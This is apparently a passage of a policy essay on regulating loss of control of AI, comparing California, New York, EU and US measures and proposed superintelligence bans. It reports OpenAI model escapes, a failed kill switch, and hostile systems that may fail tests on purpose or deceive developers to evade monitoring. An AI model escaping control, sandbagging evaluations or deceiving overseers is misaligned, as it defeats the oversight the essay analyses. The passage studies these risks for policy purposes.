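Recursive self-improvement would make this much worse. If an AI system found a way to train an equally capable successor with a tenth of the computation, and the successor did the same, two rounds would reduce the training needed from 10²⁶ operations to 10²⁴.

Tested ability is a more direct indicator of danger, but it can still give a false alarm, since a model that passes a hacking test in a laboratory may fail against a well-defended bank. Testers can also miss an ability if they don't find the right way to draw it out. A hostile system could fail on purpose, so a low score is reassuring only if there is reason to believe the model tried.

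An observed incident is stronger evidence than a test score, but a rule triggered by incidents can't impose its heavier duties until something has gone wrong. That delay is acceptable for harm that people can repair, but not for extinction. A hostile system that behaved well until it was ready to act would not set off the trigger in time. But if the trigger were worded so loosely that every escape from a test environment counted, a model that broke out only to finish its task could bring in rules meant for hostile systems.

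The share of AI research that AI does itself is the measure most directly related to recursive self-improvement, but its usefulness depends heavily on how officials count it. A threshold of AI writing half of the leading laboratories' code would already have been met, although people still supply much of the judgement in their research. Counting all research work would be better, but it would give little warning as the share approaches 100%. If AI does a fraction *f* of the work in almost no time, and people do the rest at their usual speed, research goes 1/(1 − *f*) times as fast. That is twice as fast when AI does half the work, 10 times at 90% and 100 times at 99%. A company could also stay below the threshold by having a person approve every step without really checking.

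Legislators can use two triggers in sequence. In Amodei's proposal of June 2026, a compute threshold determines which models need testing, and the test results determine which ones the government can block. This limits the number of tests, but a dangerous model below the threshold would not be tested.

### SB 1047 and the off switch

California's SB 1047 covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million to train. Before training one, a developer had to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", stopping both the training and every copy under its control. It also had to write a safety plan, and it couldn't release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". Critical harm included cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. It also included harm on that scale caused by a model acting with little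 human oversight, if a person doing the same thing would be committing a serious crime. An earlier draft would have required a senior officer to certify compliance every year under penalty of perjury.

The shutdown duty didn't extend to copies outside the developer's control, so it would have helped before an escape but not after one. It would still have made companies build an off switch and perhaps check that it worked. Such checks could matter, since the kill switch failed during OpenAI's September escape.

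Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his veto message he agreed that the state couldn't wait for a major catastrophe before acting. But he thought a law covering only the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might prove equally dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a model was used in a risky setting or for important decisions.

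DeepSeek's success four months later supported Newsom's point about size. Winter and Bullock think it would have made the bill's $100 million threshold more or less obsolete, and the legislature would have needed a new bill to change it. They favour letting an agency set such definitions, though they acknowledge that the fixed figure probably reassured startups. Newsom's point about risky settings is weaker for loss of control, because a system could escape from its developer's computers before any customer had used it.

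### What California requires now

After the veto, Newsom's working group recommended starting with transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63*. Newsom signed those ideas into law as SB 53 exactly a year after the veto, and the law took effect on 1 January 2026.

The full text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), keeps the threshold of 10²⁶ operations, so Newsom's objection about small models also applies to his own law. But SB 53's duties are lighter, so a badly placed threshold does less harm. The heavier of these duties fall on "large frontier developers", whose annual revenue, including that of affiliated companies, exceeds $500 million.

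Loss of control enters the law through its definition of catastrophic risk. This is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
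- carry out a cyberattack, or an act such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

SB 53 requires large developers to publish a plan for managing these risks, including the risk that a model used internally gets around its oversight. The plan must describe the company's own thresholds for dangerous abilities and the protections for each. A company that fails to follow its plan faces a penalty of up to $1 million, which is 0.2% of a year's revenue for the smallest company subject to this rule. The law therefore turns a company's if-then commitments into legal duties. But the company chooses the abilities, tests and protections, and it can change any of them as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

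Developers also have to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger. Loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury. An incident can count without any harm only if a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. OpenAI might not have had to report the September escape, because it apparently hurt nobody and finding a gap in an internet filter isn't clearly deception.

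That is a serious weakness because the law's main benefit is early warning. A better definition would include any escape from a developer's control, even a harmless one. The state could still keep minor reports confidential, as it does now.

SB 1047 required developers to be able to shut a model down. In mid-2025, an Assembly committee amended SB 53 so that developers would only have to disclose whether they could do so, according to a California State Assembly analysis. The final law requires neither the ability nor the disclosure.

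By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the law's definitions. It must consider whether developers can tell in advance if the law will cover them and whether outsiders can verify that. Only the legislature can change the definitions, so the threshold could stay out of date for a year or more after officials notice.

Brookings' *What Is California's AI Safety Law* presents SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later rules without freezing the technology. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) compares the law with ten principles of AI governance, finds only partial or vague agreement, and questions whether disclosure is enough for catastrophic risks. Disclosure can only help others act against a hostile system, which makes the missing duty to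 report harmless escapes more important.

### New York follows California

New York's legislature originally passed a stronger law, the RAISE Act. According to Salib's *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand Is Worth Many* (2025), it would have required companies spending at least $100 million on training to have "appropriate" safeguards against unreasonable risks of a disaster that killed over 100 people or did more than $1 billion in damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, but complained that its obligations were broad and not specific enough. She had already agreed on changes with the legislature, and signed them on 27 March 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

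The amended bill (New York State Senate, 2026) drops the duty to have appropriate safeguards and copies California's definitions almost word for word, including the gap that leaves out harmless escapes. It is stricter than California's law in some ways. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident, and penalties rise to $3 million for repeated violations. Large developers must also file a disclosure statement before they build or run a frontier model in the state, though the Act gives officials no grounds for refusing a complete statement, so the requirement falls short of a licence. A new office can add reporting and publication requirements without returning to the legislature, so it could close the gap for harmless escapes.

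The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Registration opened in November, and EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reported that the attorney general had set up a team to enforce it. Spangler's *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (2026) reported that Hochul has said the state could also require a "kill switch". That would probably take another law, because the AI oversight office's stated powers concern information. A similar Illinois law, SB 315, also takes effect in 2027.

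Salib predicted that states would copy a good law rather than write incompatible ones, and so far they have. He also argued that people who wanted a better federal law should accept the state bills on offer, since Congress was unlikely to pass anything soon, and it still hasn't passed one. But the bill he defended required companies to act reasonably as well as to publish a plan, and the state laws kept only the requirement to publish.

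### Europe's two layers

The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The law presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American figure. The developer has to notify the European Commission and can argue that its model is an exception. DeepSeek's base model used only about a third of the European figure, but the Commission can also designate models below the threshold, and it can change the threshold without new legislation. These powers make it less likely that a dangerous model escapes the rules permanently, though officials would still have to notice it.

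Developers in this group must test their models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and the Act gave the Commission power to enforce them from August 2026. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Before the Code of Practice appeared in July 2025, Druzin and colleagues wrote that the Act requires a way to stop certain systems but doesn't address a system's escape from human control. This slightly overstated the gap, since the Act's non-binding introduction mentions models that copy themselves or train other models. The Code goes much further, naming loss of control as one of four risks that companies must always assess. It also requires companies to define risk levels by measurable abilities, including at least one level their model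 hasn't reached. They must estimate when their models will reach that level and hold back a model whose risks they judge unacceptable.

The Code also treats it as a serious security breach if a model copies its own weights (the numbers that make it work) to an outside computer. The company has to report the breach within five days, even if nobody has been hurt. This rule is much closer to a useful early warning than the American definitions are, though it still wouldn't cover every escape. Signing the Code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign has to show in another way that it meets the Act's requirements.

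Winter and Bullock note that when rules apply to models rather than companies, it is often unclear whether a modified model counts as a new model, with all the duties that brings, or only as a new version of the old one. This question would come up constantly for a system that kept improving itself.

### The White House accord

President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with AI companies on 29 September 2026. *What's In A Name?* (Arnold & Porter, November 2026) explains that the administration uses "Super Intelligence" as a name for all AI. The accord is therefore not specifically about systems that greatly exceed the best humans. On 3 December the White House announced that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December (Reuters, *Trump's AI task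 force sets deadline for external auditor*, December 2026). Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the deadline for hiring auditors falls a month before the deadline for a common standard to audit against.

The commitments depend on dates rather than on what a model can do. They could still provide the outside checker that a conditional rule needs to verify whether the company has reached a trigger.

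| Measure | Who or what it covers | Main provision on control | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | Models above 10²⁶ operations and $100 million | Ability to shut down fully | Vetoed |
| SB 53 | Models above 10²⁶ operations, with more duties above $500 million in revenue | Publish and follow a plan, report incidents in 15 days | In force |
| RAISE Act | As in SB 53 | As in SB 53, but report in 72 hours | Starts 1 January 2027 |
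| EU AI Act and Code | Models above 10²⁵ operations, or by designation | Assess and reduce the risk, report incidents | In force |
| White House accord | Companies that agree | Safety teams and outside auditors | Voluntary |

### Preparing without deciding

Winter and Bullock call their own strategy "radical optionality". Governments should avoid heavy regulation for now and spend almost without limit on their ability to regulate later. This applies the theory of option value to government itself. The strategy rests on four assumptions:

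1. There is a real possibility of transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did, within ten years.
2. Nobody knows what such systems will be able to do, what risks they will bring or how best to handle them.
3. A technology this powerful, with military uses, will need some government oversight.
4. Building the capacity to govern it takes years, so governments can't wait for it to arrive.

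AI's results in 2026 make it hard to deny that transformative AI is possible, and the forecasters' disagreements support the claim of deep uncertainty. But uncertainty is a reason to be less confident in any strategy, including one that delays binding limits. Winter and Bullock rely on the observation that new technologies have usually benefited society in the long run, but that record includes only technologies that people survived.

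Some supporters of government oversight compare AI to nuclear weapons, which hardly anybody thinks private citizens should be free to buy. The comparison shows that some rules will be necessary if AI becomes as powerful as a weapon, but it doesn't show when those rules should start or how strict they should be.

New York's experience supports the claim about capacity. Its office made its first full-time hire in September 2026, nine months after the governor signed the law, even though the office's job under that law is mostly to collect information. An agency that had to judge whether a self-improving system was under control would need far rarer skills. But slow hiring also weakens the case for deciding on heavier rules later, because a legislature that had only hired experts would still need time to draft, debate and pass those rules.

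Most of the measures they propose are modest. Developers would publish what they can safely reveal and send more sensitive information to the government in confidence. An abandoned federal rule from the Biden administration would have required this confidential reporting, and they estimate that complying would have meant about five companies each sending an email every few months. They also want protection for whistleblowers, better-paid government experts, secure laboratories and more government testing, with audits to come later.

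Their argument for almost unlimited spending is less convincing. They write that even a 5% chance of "some positive impact" would justify the money a thousand times over, but that depends on the size of the impact. At a 3% risk of extinction, the expected loss is 240 million lives. A programme with a 5% chance of removing a hundred-thousandth of that danger would save 120 lives on average, worth $1.2 billion at $10 million a life. If it could remove only a millionth, it would be worth $120 million, so these estimates easily justify large budgets but not unlimited ones.

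Winter and Bullock argue that attempts to regulate technology in advance have a poor record, in reply to supporters of stricter rules who might say that preparation is too little. For example, Congress passed a law on home audio recording in 1992 that personal computers soon made mostly obsolete. They add that people who want stricter rules should support preparatory measures anyway, because these are politically achievable and would make later rules better. Both points are fair, although a late law on superintelligence might do far more damage than an obsolete law on audio recording did.

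People who distrust regulators worry instead that officials with more power and staff will look for reasons to use them. Winter and Bullock reply that elected politicians can supervise the agencies and that the power to gather information is hard to abuse. They still leave wider emergency powers out of their plan because the government might abuse them. They cite the Department of War's dispute with Anthropic, in which they think the government misused powers meant for foreign adversaries and wartime emergencies to punish the company for its position in a contract negotiation.

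Because of that omission, a government could learn that a system was escaping control and have no clear power to stop it. A conditional rule could grant a narrow power in advance, limited to a stated trigger and subject to court review. This would carry some risk of abuse, but probably less than powers that politicians wrote during an emergency.

### Small firms, self-measurement and speed

Opponents of frontier AI laws often say that paperwork hurts small companies most. Salib answers that this objection would count against almost every law, since any fine or compliance cost is harder on a startup, and that few startups can spend $100 million on training. Current state laws burden smaller developers even less. A developer with a very large model but revenue below $500 million must publish basic information and report incidents, but the civil penalties in SB 53 apply only to large developers.

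This protection creates a loophole. Investors' money isn't revenue, so a well-funded independent laboratory that sold nothing until it had built a superintelligence wouldn't count as large before then. It wouldn't have to publish a safety plan or send the state summaries of the risks from its internal models. A legislature could close the loophole by also counting what a company spends on computing. Ordinary startups would still be exempt.

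The companies that do count as large mostly test their own models, so they can test less rigorously when a high score would delay a release. SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those that are reasonable and made in good faith. Its special whistleblower protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical incidents. Other employees who noticed a danger would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects people who report violations. Independent testing would help more, if the testers had access to internal models.

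Fast self-improvement is the hardest problem for any trigger. Suppose the heavier duties take effect six months after a model reaches the trigger, with three months for the next report to arrive and three for officials to act. On some agreed scale, ability that doubles every year would grow by a factor of 1.4 in that time, but ability that doubles every month would grow 64-fold, so the trigger would have to be set at one sixty-fourth of the dangerous level. Nobody has such a scale, but the more self-improvement speeds up, the less time there will be between the trigger and the danger.

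Shortening the delay helps more than lowering the trigger. If the law required an automatic pause within a day of a continuous test reaching the limit, a model that doubled its ability every month would gain only about 2% before it stopped. OpenAI's central system can already stop a job within seconds, so the slow part is noticing the problem and deciding to give the order. The law could settle that decision in advance, but it would still need a test that worked on a system able to hide its abilities. A legislature that doubted such a test was possible would have to set the trigger so far below the danger that the rule worked much like a ban.

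## Bans on superintelligence before it is built

Some people prefer an explicit ban to a trigger that works like one. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published the Statement on Superintelligence, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement on safety and strong public support. In March 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders cited the statement in a bill, *To impose a moratorium on the construction of new data centers*, which would halt construction until Congress passed an AI safety law.

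Scientists would have to agree without a superintelligence to study, relying on theory and on tests of weaker systems. Agreement on that basis may be impossible, for the same reasons that developers may be unable to write a safety case for a superintelligence. The statement also leaves open who would declare that scientists agreed and how anyone would measure public support. An American bill and a British bill, both from September 2026, avoid these questions by setting no conditions for lifting the ban. Each ban would last until the legislature repealed it.

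### The argument for a halt

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, both of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that only a worldwide halt would be enough. Companies train an AI system by adjusting billions of numbers until its behaviour scores well, and nobody can tell from those numbers what the system's goals are. Yudkowsky and Soares expect the goals to differ from the ones the company wanted. They compare training to evolution, which gave people a taste for sweet food because sugar provides energy. People then invented sucralose, which is sweet but provides almost no energy. A superintelligence might likewise satisfy its drives in ways that nobody foresaw and that leave no room for people.

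Engineers usually correct such mistakes by trial and error. But Yudkowsky and Soares point out that researchers can practise only on systems too weak to take over. Whatever they learn has to work the first time on a system strong enough to do so, because nobody would be left to try again after a failure. Yudkowsky and Soares want every country to stop trying to build superintelligence, and suggest that nobody should run more than eight of the best AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring.

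They don't expect ordinary regulation to be enough. In *Won't the situation get better once governments get more involved?*, an online supplement to the book, they complain that people in the AI industry expect regulation to fix the problem, while many policymakers in Washington think the companies already have their systems under control.

Yudkowsky and Soares give a good reason not to count on repairing a superintelligence after its release. Their argument is less convincing if AI's abilities grow gradually, because researchers could then learn from systems that are hard to control but can't yet take over, as OpenAI did after its two escapes. Yudkowsky and Soares could answer that lessons from clumsy systems may not apply to a system that hides its mistakes.

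Their conclusion also depends on near certainty. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) predicts that smarter-than-human AI built this decade will cause an unprecedented catastrophe. Someone who put the chance of extinction at 3% could agree that training produces unpredictable goals and still think mandatory tests or a short delay would be enough.

### The American bill

Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026 and introduced it on 23 September. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban.

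Sanders and Casar's bill defines artificial superintelligence in two ways, by ability and by threat. The ability definition changed between the bill's announcement and its introduction. Their one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered any system whose abilities "match or exceed" human ones across "a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to reach that level. The introduced text covers a system that beats human performance in most domains or tasks, according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026). The threat definition covers a system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, which in the summary includes "overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government".

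The bill also bans any system with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", defined as one that "could lead to" superintelligence. It lists six, including the ability to automate AI research, hack into computers, help design weapons of mass destruction, deceive people and modify itself. The ban would cover developing, possessing, funding or deploying such a system, even inside a company.

The Casar-Sanders proposal would immediately halt work on systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations, the same threshold as Europe's. Work could resume once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. New York's much smaller AI office took nine months to make its first full-time hire, so a pause the sponsors describe as temporary could last for years. Afterwards, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. It would also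 have to submit its plans before development and get approval before release, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, a penalty the sponsors compare to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which usually means being forced to dissolve.

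### The British bill

Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced a bill drafted by the campaign group ControlAI in the House of Commons on 8 September. The group's full draft, *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, defines superintelligence by the harm it could do rather than by its intelligence. The definition covers an AI system that can seriously damage national security because it is able to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police.

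The draft makes it a crime to develop, deploy or operate such a system, to automate AI research, or to do work designed to materially improve a "precursor skill". These skills are hacking, manipulating people, acquiring money, and developing weapons or other high-risk technology. An individual could go to prison for life, and a court could fine a company £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. Intending to produce benefits or following a voluntary safety code would not be a defence.

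On 11 September more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support the bill. They also wanted him to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to seek an international agreement. The government replied that the bill was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*).

The technology minister Kanishka Narayan said in an answer that the possibility of superintelligence "must be taken seriously", according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). But in January 2026 the government told the House of Lords that people still disagreed about how to define superintelligence and whether anyone could build it, according to Westminster Brief's *Superintelligent AI* (2026). When Sobel introduced his bill, the government was considering narrower measures on national security, Figueiredo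 reported in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). In October it was still struggling to agree on how far the rules should go, Breese found in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (2026). Parliament's human rights committee was meanwhile asking for a comprehensive AI law, according to The News International's *UK Parliament urges comprehensive AI bill to tackle human rights threats* (2026).

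Bills from individual MPs very rarely become law without the government's support, as Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* explains. Sobel presented his bill as a way to make the government reckon with the threat. The Commons scheduled the bill's second reading, its first full debate, for 13 November, but seems not to have debated it that day. Davies (2026), in *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI*, described a debate on 19 November as the chamber's first on the subject. Lake, a Welsh MP from Plaid Cymru, planned to ask for binding rules on the most powerful systems and limits on "runaway machine intelligence".

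### Three test cases

A good definition would cover a superintelligence and exclude most other software. Nobody can test the bills on a superintelligence, but a lawyer can apply their wording to a current frontier model, a program that predicts protein shapes, and a large team of ordinary AI agents.

| Provision | Current frontier model | Protein predictor | Large team of ordinary agents |
|---|---|---|---|
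| US: beats people in most domains or tasks | Depends on which people | No | Depends on whether the team is one system |
| US: could disempower humanity | Probably not | No | Probably not |
| US: has a precursor characteristic | Yes | Possibly, if it could help design a weapon | Yes, if it automates AI research |
| UK: could damage security by overcoming the authorities | Possibly | No | Possibly |
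| UK: improves a precursor skill or automates AI research | Existing model allowed, but training a better hacker is a crime | No | Yes, if people don't approve each stage |

A frontier model probably beats the average adult at most written tasks, but Epoch AI's tests on its own research tasks showed that it doesn't beat the best experts. Whether the American ability definition covers today's models therefore depends on whom a court compares them with.

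The wording that Sanders and Casar first announced was even broader, because it covered systems that only matched people. On the day of the announcement, OpenAI released Astra, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, said the model could be powerful enough to qualify as AGI. If he was right, the bill would have banned Astra as a superintelligence. The October 2025 statement described superintelligence as significantly outperforming all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks, which clearly excludes current models.

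No public model is known to be able to disempower humanity, but "undermining" a government takes much less than overthrowing one. Davies reports that AI agents have breached government systems in Australia and the United States. A prosecutor might call these breaches undermining, though a court would probably read the word in light of the rest of the definition.

The British definition is similarly loose. A hacking model that helped a spy avoid the intelligence services would "circumvent" them, and could count as a superintelligence if it could also seriously damage national security. A court might therefore decide that a very good hacking tool was a superintelligence even if it was mediocre at everything else. In August 2026 OpenAI said it could no longer rule out "critical" hacking abilities in one of its models (Bilge 2026, *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI*).

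The British draft lets people keep using a model that falls outside that definition, whatever precursor skills it has. But a company that trained the next version to hack better would commit a crime, even if it wanted to find security flaws before criminals did.

Programs such as AlphaFold predict the shapes of proteins far better than any person but can't do much else, so they fall outside both main definitions. A larger biology model might have counted as superintelligence under the wording that Sanders and Casar first announced, because a prosecutor could have argued that designing enzymes, predicting how drugs bind and interpreting mutations were a broad range of tasks. The change to "most" domains or tasks largely removes that problem.

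Under the precursor characteristic concerning weapons, the American bill might still ban a model that designs proteins for medicines, because the model may also help someone design a toxin. Yet Casar has expressed excitement about medical breakthroughs from AI. The pause on advanced AI would probably not affect such models. ESM3, a large protein model from 2024, used about 10²⁴ operations, its developers reported, which is a tenth of the threshold.

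The British draft avoids this problem by counting a weapons skill only if the system can use it with little human direction. A 2025 Senate bill on AGI and national defence instead distinguishes AGI from narrow AI designed for specific domains, according to BillTrack50. Sanders and Casar could add a similar exception.

A team of agents is the hardest of the three cases. Suppose a company links 100,000 copies of a model that is only as good as an average researcher. Bengio's scenario for an intelligence explosion starts with a similar team, though its copies are as good as the best researchers. If the law treats each copy as a separate system, none exceeds human ability, and the company can lawfully build something that does the work of a superintelligence. If the law treats the whole team as one system, almost any good model might count as a superintelligence, since a user can turn one copy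 into many and the announced definition includes systems that people can easily modify. A court would also have to decide whether to compare the team with one person or with an organisation of similar size.

The British definition of an AI system is broad enough to cover a team of AI agents. It would be hard to apply if the agents belonged to many companies and became dangerous only by working together, because a prosecutor would have to find somebody who had developed or intentionally operated the whole team.

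Another proposal, Representative Brad Sherman's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, would define dangerous AI to include systems that may have "indicator properties" of self-awareness or ambition. This definition would be even harder to apply, because scientists have no accepted test for self-awareness. A system may also be hostile without being self-aware.

### Whether the American bill would outlaw today's AI

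In November 2026, Del Schlangen argued in Reason that the American bill would outlaw AI that people already use. Sanders and Casar wrote in their press release that today's models can bypass restrictions to hack into computers and can automate research to build smarter AI. The bill lists both abilities as precursor characteristics and bans AI that has either one. Schlangen also objected that the criminal penalties cover reckless as well as deliberate violations, and that the bill mentions recursive self-improvement once without defining it.

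His point about research is debatable. The bill refers to a capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. METR had estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, mainly because of AI's contribution to research. Schlangen accepts that people could disagree about whether this is great acceleration, but he thinks there is no such doubt about "automate". A court might decide that automating research means doing all of it, which the models in Epoch AI's October test couldn't do.

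Schlangen's point about hacking is stronger, since an unreleased OpenAI model had already carried out what ABC News called an autonomous cyberattack. And almost any chatbot can deceive somebody. So he is right that the bill, read literally, would ban many current systems.

Even if Sanders and Casar want to stop advanced AI development, a ban on possession would go further than a pause on training, because it would force companies to withdraw models that people already use. It might even criminalize people who had downloaded an open model. Casar probably did not intend this, since he told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems.

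### Why a ban has to cover precursors

Supporters can defend a ban on precursors even if they accept that this one is badly drafted. A law against the finished system alone would probably come too late, because developers often learn what a model can do only after they have trained it. Sobel told the Commons that a superintelligence could improve itself, copy itself and resist being shut down. The American bill would have officials supervise the destruction of any superintelligence, and the British draft would have courts order it, but by then the officials and courts might be unable to enforce anything. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, Andrea Miotti (2026), who leads ControlAI, therefore wants governments to act now instead of waiting for another warning.

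Many countries restrict chemicals that people can make into bombs, although most buyers want them for harmless purposes. These laws name particular chemicals, and a law against superintelligence should likewise name particular AI capabilities. The list should include automated AI research because it is part of recursive self-improvement. Deceiving people and helping to design weapons are also dangerous, but a system could do both without bringing anyone closer to superintelligence, so a legislature could cover them in a separate law with lighter penalties.

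Casar told an interviewer in November that a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement would be an important priority in the new Congress and might attract Republican support. Its drafters would have to define how much automation of research to prohibit. ControlAI's draft allows an AI system to shape research as long as a person approves the research's aims and methods before each important stage. If reviewers took this duty seriously, research could move only as fast as people could understand it, but the ban would achieve very little if they gave approval without checking the work.

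The think tank IFP would rather manage automated research than ban it. It recommends at least $84 million a year for CAISI, the federal testing body, better intelligence on foreign AI development, and a strategy to speed up defensive and commercial uses. This approach would preserve more of the benefits of automated research than a ban, but it would work only if officials could act quickly on what they learned.

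Some people who build AI support the American bill despite its breadth. ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026) quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, who said that superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong" and that nobody should gamble on it. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind speaking only for himself, said the current path would most likely lead to an existential catastrophe.

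Other people who worry about superintelligence would not go so far. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised Sanders and Casar for taking the subject seriously but wanted "a more measured approach". He had earlier called for an enforceable deal between the American and Chinese presidents. ABC News said the bill was unlikely to pass in a Congress that had struggled to agree on much milder rules.

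### Lessons from cloning and blinding lasers

Legislatures have sometimes banned something before anyone made it. In 1990 the British Parliament regulated research on human embryos and defined an embryo by fertilisation. Six years later scientists produced Dolly the sheep by putting the nucleus of an adult cell into an unfertilised egg. In November 2001 the High Court ruled that the 1990 law didn't cover human embryos made this way. Within three weeks Parliament passed an Act that made it a crime, punishable by up to ten years in prison, to place in a woman an embryo created by a method other than fertilisation.

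The new Act banned one physical step that takes place months before any birth and that a doctor could easily recognise, so it didn't need to define a cloned person. It left research on cloned embryos legal under licence. Parliament also had time to correct its mistake, since nobody had cloned a person in the meantime. A legislature that discovered a gap in its definition of superintelligence might not have three weeks to close it.

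In 1995 governments agreed to ban laser weapons "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness. Prototypes existed, but no army had widely deployed them. The agreement defines blindness by the result of an ordinary eye test, and it allows rangefinders and other military lasers that might blind someone by accident. A ban based on a product's intended function would fit AI badly, because engineers don't design a model's abilities one by one. A company might produce a superintelligence while trying to build a better office assistant. The recklessness offence in the British draft is meant to address this, but a jury would have to decide whether the company had ignored a danger that experts dispute.

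American courts can strike down a criminal statute as too vague if ordinary people can't tell what it forbids. In 2015 the Supreme Court did this to a clause on crimes that presented "a serious potential risk" of injury. A characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence is probably no clearer. The six listed characteristics have a better chance of surviving, since testers can at least look for a specific ability such as hacking.

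A ban would be easiest to enforce if it applied to something developers could recognise before they did it, as doctors can with placing an embryo. Developers would know before training a model whether it would exceed a stated amount of computing, and inspectors could check the records afterwards. The 10²⁵ pause is therefore the most workable part of the American bill, though it would stop many models that are nowhere near superintelligence and miss a dangerous one that needed less computing. A rule against letting AI conduct AI research without human approval would target the danger more directly but be harder to check. If rules like these were in place, the general ban on superintelligence would mostly explain their purpose.

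Few powerful people wanted to clone humans or use weapons that blind soldiers, whereas some of the world's richest companies want to build superintelligence. Those companies could also move their work abroad, and the British draft doesn't apply to work done wholly outside the country. MIRI warns in *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* that restraining developers in the United States alone would not be enough.

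## Restraint when rival states may not follow

Opponents of national limits on AI can accept that superintelligence would be dangerous and still argue that if one country restrains its developers and others don't, somebody else will build the dangerous system anyway, probably with less care. Of the five premises in the case for early rules, this race objection challenges only premise 5, that measures available now would lower the risk with acceptable downsides.

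In the earlier example, a law that cost 5 units prevented an expected loss of 6. If there is an even chance that a foreign laboratory builds the same system without the law's precautions, the law prevents an expected loss of only 3, so it costs more than it saves. The same is true whenever that chance exceeds one in six.

The objection that rivals may not follow often mixes two fears. One is that the rival's system will be hostile, which would be as bad for the rival as for everybody else. The other is that the system will obey the rival, who will use it to dominate other countries. A rival government would have its own reason to stop if it expected a hostile system, but not if it expected an obedient one. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, sides with President Trump's view of AI as a contest that somebody wins, which makes sense only if the winner can control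 the system.

### A game between two states

Suppose states A and B each choose either to restrain their AI developers or to race. The first number for each outcome is its value to A, and the second is its value to B.

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

A does better by racing whatever B does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if B holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if B races. The same is true for B, so both race and get 1 each, although each would get 3 if both held back. In this prisoner's dilemma, the race objection is right. Even a signed treaty wouldn't help without enforcement, because each state would gain by breaking it.

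Now suppose that any race, by one state or both, has a probability *p* of causing a catastrophe that costs each side 100. Every outcome except mutual restraint gets worse by 100*p*. Racing against a restrained rival is worth 4 − 100*p*, which is less than 3 once *p* exceeds 1%. Above that level, restraint is the best reply to restraint. But racing remains the best reply to racing, because 1 − 100*p* is always more than 0 − 100*p*. At a risk of 3%, the outcomes are:

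| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 3, 3 | −3, 1 |
| A races | 1, −3 | −2, −2 |

Neither state now wants to cheat a rival that holds back, but each needs to be confident that the other will. Game theorists call this an assurance game. If A thinks B will hold back with probability *s*, A should do the same when *s* is above 1/(100*p*). That is one in three at a risk of 3%, and two in three at 1.5%. At the superforecasters' 0.38%, no amount of trust is enough, because the game is still a prisoner's dilemma. (As before, the risk if states actually go ahead could be higher than that figure.)

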